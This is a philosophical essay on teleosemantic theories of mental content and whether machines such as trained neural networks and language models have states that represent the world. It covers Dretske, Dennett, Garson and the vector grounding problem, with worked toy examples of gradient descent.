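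Dretske leaves the nerve impulses that trigger our movements to biology. He thinks content belongs to the structuring causes, which means it helps to explain why a certain inner state leads to a certain movement. Butlin draws three conditions on content from this theory. A state R must correlate with a feature E of the environment, the system must learn to produce behaviour B when in R, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

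In the bird that learns to eat red pellets, R is the visual state, E is the presence of a red pellet and B is pecking. The bird meets the third condition because the reward for pecking depends on R's correlation with E. If R had correlated with red pebbles instead, pecking when in R would have brought no reward, and the connection between R and pecking would not have formed.

Once the connection has formed, Dretske says, R has the function of indicating red pellets, so it can be wrong, for instance if an experimenter puts down a red bead. He is willing to say that a bird in state R believes there is a red pellet in front of it. Stich, describing a rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on, cautions that such a state may be only a "proto-belief". According to Ludwig, Dretske also identifies a basic desire for something with the tendency to form such connections when behaviour leads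 to that thing.

### Why Dretske thought intelligence could not be artificial

Suppose an engineer builds a robot bird. Its camera puts it into a state R whenever a red pellet is in view, and the engineer wires the circuit for R to the motor that makes the robot peck. R now correlates with red pellets and triggers pecking, as it does in the real bird.

The robot's pecking and the real bird's have different structuring causes. R makes the robot peck because the engineer believed that R correlated with red pellets and wanted the robot to peck at them. The correlation matters only because he knew about it. If he had misread the camera's manual and R had really correlated with shadows, he would have soldered the same wire in the same place. In the real bird, no connection would have formed without the correlation. The content that explains the robot's behaviour is therefore the content of the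 engineer's thoughts.

Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, drew a sweeping conclusion from this sort of consideration. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A system's behaviour is intelligent only if the system's own thoughts govern it, which means that their content helps to explain the behaviour.
2. Content can do this only by helping to explain why the system's states came to cause that behaviour.
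3. In an artificial system, the designer's knowledge and purposes explain this instead.
4. So the behaviour of an artificial system is never intelligent.

The third step is true of the robot bird, but not of everything people build. Butlin finds Dretske's conclusion surprising because Dretske had already discussed learning in connectionist systems, or neural networks, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske also wrote to Dennett that we could, at least in principle, create an artefact that "acquired original intentionality", though not one that had it from the moment of its creation. These remarks are consistent with the 1993 paper only if "artificial" describes where a system's abilities came from, not who built it. On that reading, the claim is much weaker than the slogan that intelligence can't be artificial, because an artefact can be intelligent, though only to the extent that its intelligence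 isn't the designer's work.

### Does content really do any work in the bird?

The argument against the robot depends on a contrast with the bird, and Ludwig doubts that content explains the bird's behaviour either. R gets the function of indicating red pellets by coming to cause pecking for the right reason. R therefore already causes pecking by the time it has this function, so the function can't explain why it does. The earlier correlation explains that. A defender of Dretske can reply that we point to that correlation when we mention R's content, but Ludwig asks why we don't then just mention the correlation.

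This is a serious objection to Dretske's account of how reasons explain actions. It weakens the contrast between bird and robot less, because the correlation shaped the bird's wiring directly but shaped the robot's only through someone's opinion about it. However, Dretske can no longer say without qualification that content helps explain the bird's behavior but not the robot's.

Ludwig's other main objection is that beliefs aren't tied to particular behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on his temperament and what else he believes and wants. Reward can explain how one state became connected with pecking, but it is much less clear how reward could give a state the right effects in combination with countless others, including in combinations that have never occurred. If it can't, Dretske's theory covers only very simple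 thoughts, and passing his test would show little about whether a machine could believe that someone had insulted it.

Dretske's theory also has trouble explaining when mistakes become possible. Buckner (2022) explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske at first required a perfect correlation, with the probability of E given R equal to 1. That makes it clear what R represents, but the bird can then never be in R by mistake while it is learning. Real learners make mistakes all the time, and they never entirely stop learning. Jerry Fodor asked whether a whistle blows when practice ends, so that errors count from then on. If Dretske settles for an imperfect correlation, errors during learning become possible, but R will then correlate to some degree with many things, and the problem of the frog's state returns. Flies and small, dark, moving specks both predict reward to some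 extent, so the history of reward doesn't seem to settle which of them the state represents.

### Can a designer prepare the content in advance?

Paul McNamara, replying to Dretske in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), accepts Dretske's general approach but thinks it leaves more room for artificial intelligence than Dretske saw. He distinguishes a system's acquiring a representational state from a state's becoming representational. Similarly, someone can come to own a valuable painting by buying one that is already valuable or by owning a cheap one when the artist becomes famous. Dretske's theory may require that a state become representational through the system's dealings with its environment, but it doesn't follow that the state itself has to arise that way.

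An engineer could therefore build a machine with states that don't represent anything yet but are "destined" to do so. If the engineer knows where the machine will work and how it will respond to what it encounters there, he can predict what each state will come to represent and what effect this will have. McNamara calls the result a tempered version of the classical dream of AI.

How much the engineer can build in advance depends on the third condition. If he solders R to the pecking motor permanently, successful pecking will never make the correlation a reason for the connection. But he could build the robot so that a connection fades unless it leads to reward. The connection between R and pecking would then exist from the start, but after a few weeks it would remain partly because R correlates with red pellets. It isn't obvious that Dretske would call this learning, but the correlation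 would play the same role as it does in the bird, so the engineer would not have supplied the content, even though he foresaw it.

### Why only learning?

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, asks the more basic question of why learning should have to connect a state with the right behaviour when evolution or design could do it just as well. A newly hatched cuckoo looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge, without ever having learned to do so. If the states that guide it can't represent anything, the theory leaves out a great deal of what animals do.

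Dretske accepted this consequence and wrote to Dennett that there are no innate beliefs, because we appeal to beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an animal acquires during its own life. Dennett replied that evolution is also a process of trial and error, so if rewards can give a learned connection its function over a bird's lifetime, selection can give an innate one its function over the lifetime of the species.

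The simplest defence of Dretske is that without the learning requirement, far too many things would have thoughts. The scarlet gilia, a plant he discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season and cause the change. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. Butlin rightly finds this defence unsatisfying, because it shows which cases the requirement excludes but not why learning makes the difference. He suggests that one might add a requirement of autonomy, which a standard AI textbook defines as some independence from what a system's designers knew.

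That suggestion works better against the thermostat than against the cuckoo. The cuckoo's ancestors did well because their inner states correlated with the presence of eggs, so the correlation shaped the cuckoo's wiring without depending on anyone's beliefs about eggs. Dretske could say that the correlation held in the ancestors and not in this particular chick, but he would need a further argument to show that this matters. His case against hand-wired machines can therefore succeed even if Dennett is right about evolution, and theorists such as Millikan and Papineau, who think that evolved states have content, can still use it.

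### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's best-known reply to the view that an artefact's content must be borrowed is a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. Someone might decide to build a motorway through a fixed installation, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy. Other people have had the same idea, and your robot will have to compete and cooperate with theirs. Because you will be asleep, it must make its own plans, some of which may take a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

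If artefacts have only derived content, this robot only behaves as if it plans, and any content its states have comes from your wish to stay alive. Dennett points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. By the same reasoning, our own content would derive from our genes, which can't think.

Dennett admits that the robot, unlike us, had an engineer with foresight. This difference matters a good deal to Papineau, who thinks original content needs a "blind" designer. But Dennett thinks our content is as derivative as the robot's, and that this has two unwelcome results: we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, and where it is unclear what natural selection favoured a state for, there is no fact about what the state means. Millikan agrees with much of this, but she thinks that such unclear cases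 are local and that most of our states have fairly definite contents.

The story makes it hard to maintain that a thing lacks content of its own just because it has a maker. A robot that outlives everyone who knew its designers, and pursues goals they never thought of, doesn't seem to be a tool in the way an encyclopedia is. But Dennett's robot can also learn from its mistakes, which makes the story less effective against Dretske than against Searle. Dretske thought that some of the robot's states probably would acquire natural functions during its first days or years of service. He and Dennett disagree about whether the robot has content of its own on the day it leaves the workshop.

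### Which machines does the argument reach?

Dretske's argument is strongest against machines in which someone deliberately connected each state with its effect, such as the coin detector, the thermostat and a rule-based medical expert system. The expert system suggests an infection in response to a high temperature because doctors knew that the two go together. If its states have content, that content derives from its makers or users, unless functions that people give a machine can also count as the machine's own.

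Trained machines are different because their designers usually don't know which internal states correlate with what. No designer decided which pattern of activity in AlexNet, the image classifier, should lead to the answer "panda". The designers' knowledge explains why the network was trained, but not why that pattern leads to that answer, so the third step of Dretske's argument fails.

Someone who wants to extend the argument to trained machines would need a further argument. They might argue that training isn't the right kind of learning or selection, or that the designers' choice of what to reward makes the resulting content theirs. The second argument looks weak on its own, since a person who teaches a pigeon to peck at a green disc also chooses what to reward, and nobody concludes that the pigeon's states are about nothing.

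Many real machines are partly hand-wired and partly trained. A robot might recognise pedestrians with a trained network and then brake because an engineer programmed it to. Dretske's argument applies to each connection separately, so it covers the robot's braking but might not cover its recognition of pedestrians.

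## Does training count as a history of selection?

AlexNet's "panda" answers come from its training rather than from its designers' knowledge of pandas. On an etiological theory, its states can have content of their own only if training is the right kind of history. The obvious way to find out whether it is would be to compare training with natural selection.

### The comparison part by part

Butlin thinks natural selection and learning create standards of success and failure in the same way, and he identifies five elements they share.

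| Element | Natural selection | Training a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something with features that can change | A population and its traits | A network and its weights |
| An environment | The surroundings in which the organisms live | The training data and the method of scoring |
| Inputs | The conditions that a generation faces | An example, such as a picture |
| Outputs | What the organisms do | The network's answer |
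| Feedback | How many offspring they leave | The error, or a reward |

Butlin admits that the analogy between training and selection is imperfect. For instance, an animal's behaviour changes its surroundings, while a classifier's answer affects only the error (this matters more for whether a system has goals). But feedback plays the same role in both. A trait spreads if its effects help organisms to leave offspring, and a combination of weights persists if its effects on the output keep the error low. In both cases, the feature's past effects explain why it is there.

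Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea in replying that, unlike the leak, selection and learning from feedback build complex abilities over many rounds and enable a system to reach the same outcome under varying conditions.

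### A network with two weights

Consider a network with two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and one output:

output = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

Each unit has the value +1 or −1. The target is +1 if a picture shows a panda and −1 if it doesn't. Unit h₁ always matches the target, while h₂ is unrelated to it. The weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.4, so at first the output depends only on h₂.

Gradient descent on half the squared error changes each weight by η × (target − output) × (the unit's value), where η is the learning rate, here 0.5. Suppose the picture shows a panda:

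- If h₂ is +1, the output is 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. Both weights rise by 0.3.
- If h₂ is −1, the output is −0.4, which is 1.4 too low. w₁ rises by 0.7 and w₂ falls by 0.7.

These cases are equally common, and pictures without pandas produce the same changes. So on average w₁ rises by 0.5 and w₂ falls by 0.2. For any starting weights, the average changes are:

change in w₁ = η(1 − w₁)
change in w₂ = −ηw₂

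If each step makes the average change, the weights go from (0, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.2) and then to (0.75, 0.1). They approach (1, 0), where the output always equals the target.

The link from h₁ grows because h₁ correlates with the target. If h₂ had matched the target and h₁ had been unrelated to it, the same procedure would have taken the same starting weights to (0, 0.7) and then (0, 0.85). The programmers don't need to know which unit correlates with pandas, or that either does. Etiological theories, including Dretske's, need this kind of explanation.

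At the first step, w₁ is 0 and the link has no effect on the output. The weight grows because of what a slightly stronger link would do, whereas etiological theories appeal to effects that a thing has actually had. From the second step onwards, the link does have such effects. At a weight of 0.5, it already makes the output more accurate. If h₁ then stopped correlating with the target, the next step would cut the weight to 0.25, but because the correlation continues, the weight rises to 0.75. A new mutation has no selected function when it first appears, and it seems best to say that the link likewise acquires its function only after the first step.

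### Goldstein and Levinstein's argument

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on mental representation, including the teleosemantic condition that a representation come from a process of selection. They describe training as a form of artificial selection. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to survive, as traits that increase fitness do, so a configuration's function depends on its role in lowering the loss.

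They acknowledge one "crucial disanalogy", which is that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because natural selection and training are both forms of optimisation, and optimisation gives a clear sense to the idea of a goal and to the difference between pursuing it normally and abnormally.

I think they are right that direction doesn't matter, but this reason isn't enough. A ball that rolls into a valley also moves towards a minimum, but it hasn't malfunctioned if it gets stuck on a ledge. How well something works helps explain why a weight stays where it is, but not why the ball does. So the argument has to depend on why the weights persist, not just on the existence of a minimum.

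### Do the changes have to be random?

We can test whether direction matters by training the two-weight network blindly. Suppose a program repeatedly picks a weight at random, adds or subtracts 0.1, and keeps the change only if the average loss falls. The average loss is ½[(1 − w₁)² + w₂²], which starts at 0.58. Raising w₁ by 0.1 reduces it to 0.485, and lowering w₂ by 0.1 reduces it to 0.545. The opposite changes increase the loss, so the program reverses them. After fourteen successful changes, the weights are (1, 0).

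Gradient descent reaches nearly the same result much faster because it calculates which changes would help instead of trying them. But the link from h₁ grows for the same reason in both cases.

Something similar holds for large networks. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a result from 2021 that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent with some random noise added. It also describes a general law, due to Frank, that covers both gradient descent and natural selection:

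Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, f is a force that pushes them in some direction, M is a metric that rescales the force, b is a bias and ξ is noise. The processes differ only in how they fill in these terms. But the law also covers Newton's method, and when a student uses that method to find the lowest point of a curve, the answer doesn't acquire a function. So the shared mathematics suggests that direction is not a deep difference between the processes, but it doesn't show that training creates functions.

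Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes a broader category that includes both processes. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Training supplies some randomness because each step uses a random sample of the data. In the two-weight network, for instance, the useless link gets stronger on half of the first examples, although it weakens on average. Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation but sees little harm in including biased searches. Arthur also compares training with selective breeding, but the comparison is imperfect because a breeder chooses which animals mate and doesn't make useful mutations more likely.

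None of the main teleosemantic theories requires variation to be random. Papineau's comes closest by requiring a "blind" designer, but the designer only has to lack thoughts about the result. Calculating a gradient is arithmetic and involves no such thoughts.

### Does selection need a population?

Training differs from natural selection in that it changes a single network rather than a population. Some philosophers, including Elliott Sober, have held that selection essentially happens to populations.

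Arthur disagrees and adapts an example from Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and only one sequence opens it. If all the wheels spin at random once a second, opening the lock will take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops when it reaches the right letter, opening it will take about ten minutes at most. Only one lock is involved, and it doesn't reproduce. Arthur adds that the word "selection" implies several options but not several individuals, as when someone selects a dish from a menu. His example shows that improvements can accumulate without a population, but it doesn't show whether the letters that stay in place have functions.

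Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) suits training in one respect, which is that it doesn't require things with functions to reproduce. On his theory, a thing's function is the activity that led to its reproducing more or lasting longer than its rivals. But he still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances, so that the rocks on a beach in Kingsbury's example don't count as having functions. Neander objected that rocks in a pile meet this requirement, because they grind against each other. Garson replies that in a real population most pairs of members interact. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch. When several nerve endings compete for one muscle fibre in a newborn rat, every pair interacts, because only one ending will keep its place.

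Garson takes the relevant population to be the set of connections competing for the same target, rather than the whole brain. In an artificial network, that would be the weights leading into one unit. An experiment with kittens shows how to tell whether such connections compete. If one eye is covered from birth, most cells in the visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, since a kitten deprived of sight in both eyes keeps cells that respond to both. The connections from the working eye must be displacing the others.

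The two-weight network fails the equivalent test. The link from h₂ fades at the same average rate whether or not h₁ is there, so the links don't compete. On Garson's theory, the link from h₁ therefore has no function, just as a hard rock has none when it outlasts a soft one.

The result changes if h₂ matches the target too. Both weights then change by η(1 − w₁ − w₂), so they go from (0, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7) and stop. Without h₁, w₂ would have continued to 1. The links now compete, because each reduces the error left for the other to correct. More generally, if h₁ matches the target and has a correlation of r with h₂, the average change in w₁ is η(1 − w₁ − rw₂), so the links compete more as r increases. Units in large networks are often positively correlated, so many of their weights may satisfy Garson's condition to some degree.

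Other writers also find something like a population inside a single network. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) points out that a large network's random starting weights contain many different patterns, some of them useful by chance. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) treats groups of parameters as a population to work out which ones a network can do without. A group's fitness reflects its relative contribution to learning. In the simplest version, which uses a standard equation from evolutionary theory, a group's share grows only if its fitness is above average, and other groups' shares shrink as a result.

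It would be strange, though, if a link lost its function merely because no other unit could do the same job. Garson requires competition in order to exclude rocks, but feedback already distinguishes training from erosion, since a link lasts because the network gives better answers with it and a rock lasts because it is hard. On Shea's theory, learning with feedback is enough to stabilise an outcome, even in a single system with no competition inside it. So theories that require a population can't derive functions from training, and Garson's can only where there is competition, but Shea's can without either.

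### Does anything have to reproduce?

Training adjusts weights and doesn't copy them, so it can't produce functions in the sense of Neander's 1991 definition.

Garson argues that requiring reproduction is arbitrary. Philosophers adopted historical theories of function because these theories distinguish functions from lucky accidents, help explain why a thing is there, and allow for malfunction. Retention without copying can do all of this. In the two-weight network, the link from h₁ has the function of making the output match the target, not of slightly warming the computer chip, although it does both. Its contribution to the output explains why the link is still there. If a fault reversed the sign of h₁, the link would malfunction. Garson adds that even trial-and-error learning, which many of these philosophers accept as a source of functions, arguably retains a disposition rather than copying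 behaviour.

Garson denies that every change in a connection creates a function. According to Hebb's rule, connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, but Garson thinks that this alone can only amplify functions that already exist. The two-weight network shows how Hebbian learning differs from learning with feedback. At the start, the output is 0.4 × h₂, so h₂ and the output always have the same sign. Hebb's rule would therefore strengthen the useless link from h₂ to the output, while gradient descent weakens it.

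Millikan's theory requires copying, but Garson notes that it still allows new connections in the brain to have derived functions, because evolution has copied the brain's general capacity to rewire itself. One could say the same about training. Programmers copy the code for gradient descent from one project to the next because it has reduced errors before, so the procedure has a function and the weights it produces have derived functions. Garson considers this appeal to derived functions unnecessary for the brain.

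Training can therefore give a network's parts functions on several etiological theories, but these functions need not involve pandas or anything else in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that states can get functions from learning as well as from selection. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports their view that training has selected the way a language model responds to inputs, but doubts that predicting missing words gives the model a function that involves the world.

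### Frozen and copied networks

Engineers often fix a network's weights before releasing it, so it can no longer learn. Butlin argues that such a system can still be an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. The same reasoning applies to content. If training stops with the two-weight network at (0.75, 0.1), h₁ still drives the output because it correlated with the target. Similarly, someone who can't form new memories after a brain injury still has his old beliefs.

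Freezing the weights settles Fodor's question to Dretske about when errors start to count, because it gives learning a definite end. If h₁ later stops matching pandas, its link keeps the same function and the network starts making mistakes. If the network were still training, the link would begin to weaken, and it would be unclear when its function had changed.

A company may copy the trained weights onto thousands of computers. The copies were never trained themselves, but their history includes the original's training. A copy's first weight is 0.75 because the original's was, and the original's was 0.75 because h₁ correlated with the target. The person who copies the file needn't know anything about h₁, unlike the engineer who wired the robot bird. Copying even strengthens the case on Millikan's theory, since if the company copies the weights because they worked well, the copies have direct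 functions as well as derived ones. A copying error that changed 0.75 to −0.75 would produce a faulty link.

Engineers routinely move weights between machines, sometimes in the middle of training, and it would be odd if the network's states lost their content each time. This counts against the view that only the machine that did the learning has the functions.

### Networks that are right by accident

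Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose these happen to be 0.75 and 0.1, so that the untrained network gives the same answers as the trained one. This is plausible with two weights, though with billions it would be about as unlikely as Swampman. On an etiological theory, the untrained network's links don't have functions yet. Butlin accepts the corresponding result for Swampman, who he thinks would not immediately be an agent.

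One average step of training changes the accidental network's weights to (0.875, 0.05). Most of the first weight is still due to luck. But if h₁ had been unrelated to the target, the step would have cut that weight to 0.375, so h₁'s correlation with the target now helps to explain why the link is strong. On a theory based on retention, the link could therefore have a function almost at once.

A harder case is a network that starts at exactly (1, 0). Its answers are always right, so the error is always zero and training never changes a weight. But after a thousand examples, its weights have passed a test that would have changed them if they had been wrong. If passing the test is enough for a function, then this network differs in content from an identical one that has sat unused on a disk, even though training changed nothing. Garson could deny that the link from h₁ has gained a function,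 because training didn't favor it over a rival. Shea's theory is harder to apply, since it's unclear whether a system has learned anything if feedback never changes it. This case seems worse for etiological theories than the monkey whose first and tenth reaches for a grape involve the same brain processes, because the monkey has at least eaten between those reaches.

### Abilities that appear only in the prompt

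A language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model, small grids of zeros with a single 1. The prompt labelled the position of the 1 in several grids with words such as "left" or "north", and the model then labelled new grids. It could do this even in rotated grids, where the words no longer had their usual meanings.

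Training presumably never favoured using "north" for that direction. The examples weren't feedback in Shea's sense either, because they weren't consequences of anything the model had done, although a user's corrections could be. An etiological theorist's best option is Millikan's idea of derived functions. Pretraining favours mechanisms that use earlier text to predict later text. If such a mechanism produces a temporary state that tracks the new meaning of "north", that state has a derived function, just as a new shade of a chameleon's skin does.

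This works only if training favoured the mechanism because it adapts to patterns in the text. A prompted ability might instead be a by-product, like a nose's ability to hold up glasses. The model's answers alone can't show which it is. Researchers would need to find the mechanism inside the network and work out whether it reduced the loss during training by doing the same kind of thing it does when the model is prompted.

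## Are a language model's states about the world or about text?

Even if training gives a language model's internal states functions of their own, those functions might concern only text, not the things text describes, such as kings or rashes. Pretraining optimizes a model only to predict text. A state that improves its predictions might track a fact, or just the wording that usually goes with that fact.

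### Facts and wording

Suppose that a model's training text contains 100 passages that begin "The king of England before John was". Eighty continue with "Richard", which is correct, and twenty with "Henry". If the model gives "Richard" a probability of q and "Henry" the rest, its average loss is:

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when q is 0.8. A model that was 99 per cent sure of the right answer would have a loss of about 0.93, so training would make it less sure. If eighty of the passages had continued with "Henry", training would have favoured "Henry", because pretraining fits the model to the wording of the passages even when that wording doesn't match the facts.

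This may not show that the model's states are about text. Suppose the eighty correct passages come from textbooks and the other twenty from a website full of mistakes. A model that can tell the two sources apart can bring its loss close to zero. It might have one state that tracks who reigned before John and another that tracks whether the writer is reliable, or it might have one that tracks how textbooks continue and another that tracks how the website does. Both arrangements predict these passages perfectly, so training rewards them equally. The arrangement that tracks the king might do better over a larger collection, because the same state could also help predict passages about John's brother or the Third Crusade.

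The frog's detector raises a similar problem, since it tracks both flies and small, dark, moving things. But whatever the frog's state represents is in the pond, whereas a language model has no beliefs about England if all of its states are about wording.

### A text predictor and a medical chatbot

In an article published online in 2021, Butlin argued that GPT-3 represented only language. He reasoned that a system needs information about whatever makes its behaviour succeed or fail, so we can infer what its parts probably represent from the function of the whole system. GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a likely way, and for that it needed information about which words tend to follow which.

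A medical chatbot would be meant to diagnose its user and recommend what to do. It would most likely do this by building a representation of the user's condition during the conversation, for example that the user has a red patch of skin on one calf. If there is no such patch, the diagnosis will probably be wrong. So a chatbot could represent rashes even though, like GPT-3, it receives and produces only text.

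GPT-3 seemed to know a lot of trivia. It answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in one test correctly without any examples or helpful context. Butlin, who also used the example of the king before John, suggested two explanations for answers like this. GPT-3 might represent that John succeeded Richard, or that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He preferred the second, partly because he expected GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. This is weak evidence, because a model that tracked both the facts and people's mistakes about them would also repeat the mistakes when predicting the words of someone who made them.

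People can use GPT-3 to answer questions about the world, and one might think that this gives it a function that involves the world. Butlin replied by distinguishing two kinds of function that an artefact can have. Its proper function is the performance that guided its makers when they produced or modified it. A use that played no part in shaping it gives it only an expedient function, as when someone props a door open with a dictionary. He held that only proper functions fix content, because when we explain behaviour by what a state represents, we appeal to a disposition that an earlier process of selection shaped. (*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this restriction and bases content on what people design, deploy or use a system for.)

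Butlin thought that having the concept of a rash requires more than representing rashes. The system must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and that a calf is red, it must also be able to represent that the ankle is red and the calf is swollen. This ability would help a medical chatbot, because swelling matters to many different diagnoses.

He also didn't think a chatbot needs to have had a headache to have the concept of one. According to social externalism, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge defended in the 1970s, what people's words and concepts refer to depends partly on the community whose language they speak. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether the tree outside is an elm. A chatbot's ignorance of headaches would be a more extreme case.

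Butlin has since modified his position, and today's chatbots don't clearly belong to either of his categories. If a company merely instructs a pretrained model to act as a triage nurse, the model's medical function is only expedient. If the company instead trains the model further on whether its diagnoses were right, the function is proper. The fine-tuning of general-purpose chatbots lies between these cases, so the content of their states may depend on exactly what the fine-tuning rewards.

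### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, except to the people who interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which unfamiliar symbols are defined only by more unfamiliar symbols. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call the modern version of this puzzle the vector grounding problem. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with these vectors. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors, but this similarity doesn't obviously connect a vector with anything in the world.

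Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It has never seen a coconut, so its signals about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the person who reads them.

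*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that a language model's states can be about the world if they meet two conditions. The states must carry information about things in the world, and training must have favoured them because they carry it. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People with experience of the world wrote the training text, so its patterns carry information about the world indirectly. Most people likewise know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

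To argue that models meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. An answer now succeeds because it is true, rather than because it is a probable continuation of a text. If a state persists because it helps the model give true answers, it has the function of tracking the facts that make those answers true. It can keep this function even if the model still gets many things wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training a model to be helpful also involves the world, because advice helps only if it works.

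Grindrod, a philosopher of language, finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content, because it is a relatively minor stage of training and models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content, since many simple animals have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive results without any.

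That answers Grindrod's objection, but their view has a consequence that many people will find at least as odd. Suppose pretraining alone happened to give one model exactly the weights that a second model got from pretraining and fine-tuning. The two would respond identically to every question. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the states that get their content from fine-tuning in the second model would lack that content in the first. Unlike Swampman, the first model has been through a long process of learning, but that process didn't include the fine-tuning those states need to have that content.

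### Do judges reward the truth or what they believe?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models have trouble meeting the teleosemantic condition on history. It concludes that a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together and how often), and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards the beliefs that people express in text and in their assessments of the model's answers.

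When judges' beliefs differ from the facts, fine-tuning might train a model to match the beliefs, just as pretraining trains it to match the wording of its text. A judge who wants to reward true answers can only reward the answers he believes are true. If all the judges believe that Henry was king before John, they will train the model to say "Henry", even though they are all trying to make it accurate.

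This argument may also apply to causes that affect training more directly than beliefs do. A judge's belief affects the model only by leading the judge to press one button rather than another, and the button press affects it only by changing a number in a calculation. If a state had to be about whatever most directly affected training, a model's states would be about those numbers. A rat's learning likewise depends on dopamine in its brain, but nobody thinks that the rat's states represent dopamine. So anyone who says that a model's states are about the judges' beliefs needs a reason to trace the reward back that far and no further.

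Papineau's idea of a specific function suggests a reason for going further. A frog's prey-catching system has done its job even if the frog can't digest the fly, and perhaps a model that gives the right answer has likewise done its job even if an ignorant judge marks it wrong. But this assumes the judge is part of the mechanism that rewards the model for dealing with the world. If the judge is instead part of the world the model has to deal with, as a customer is for a salesman, then the model's job is to please the judge. Etiological theories weren't designed to decide between these two views of the judge, and it isn't clear that they do.

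Human education suggests that when people reward a learner, the learner's thoughts needn't be about those people's beliefs. A pupil might learn about Richard I only to get good marks from a teacher who is sometimes mistaken, but the pupil's thoughts would still be about Richard, not the teacher's opinions. A defender of the ICML paper could reply that the pupil already had many thoughts about people from dealing with them, and could use those to form a thought about a king, while a language model has nothing similar to start from.

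The argument about beliefs also applies only where someone's opinion decides the reward. When a program scores a model's code by running it, the code works or fails regardless of anyone's opinion, although a person usually decided what counts as working. Robots are another example. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's position and movements. Training favours some of these models' states because they help choose movements that have the right effect.

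However, a body isn't enough to make a model's states about the world. An earlier system, SayCan, used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that attaching the model to a robot did not affect the content of its states.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* doesn't treat its conclusion as a reason to dismiss language models. It argues that a system can be competent in matters about the world, and in particular can understand them, without having states directed at the world. Functionalists might welcome this, because a system's present organisation could then be enough for understanding even if its history gave its states the wrong content to be beliefs about the world.

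### Does the model have to deal with the world itself?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that training a model to produce good text can never connect its states with the world, even if those judging the text reward only truth. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper.) He finds teleosemantics convincing for frogs because a frog lives in the world that its states represent and goes hungry if its detector fails. A language model learns from text, not from encounters with things, and is trained to write well rather than to cope with its surroundings. The judges know about the world, and the model is connected with the world only through them.

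Cojocariu also points out that a passing fly controls the frog's detector, which stops firing if the fly disappears. But fires have only remotely influenced the states that a model uses to produce the word "fire", through the people who wrote about them.

He illustrates the difference with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. As their lives change, "outside" will come to mean a deadly near-vacuum, and "storm" will mean dust rather than rain. The model will keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what they write.

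The example shows that a model's information can be out of date, but so can a person's. Someone who comes back from a year in Antarctica may believe that last year's prime minister is still in office. The belief is false because it doesn't respond to the change of government, but it is still about the prime minister. On an etiological theory, a state that no longer fits its surroundings is a typical case of misrepresentation. The settlers could also tell the model that it was on Mars, and it would probably stop recommending fresh air.

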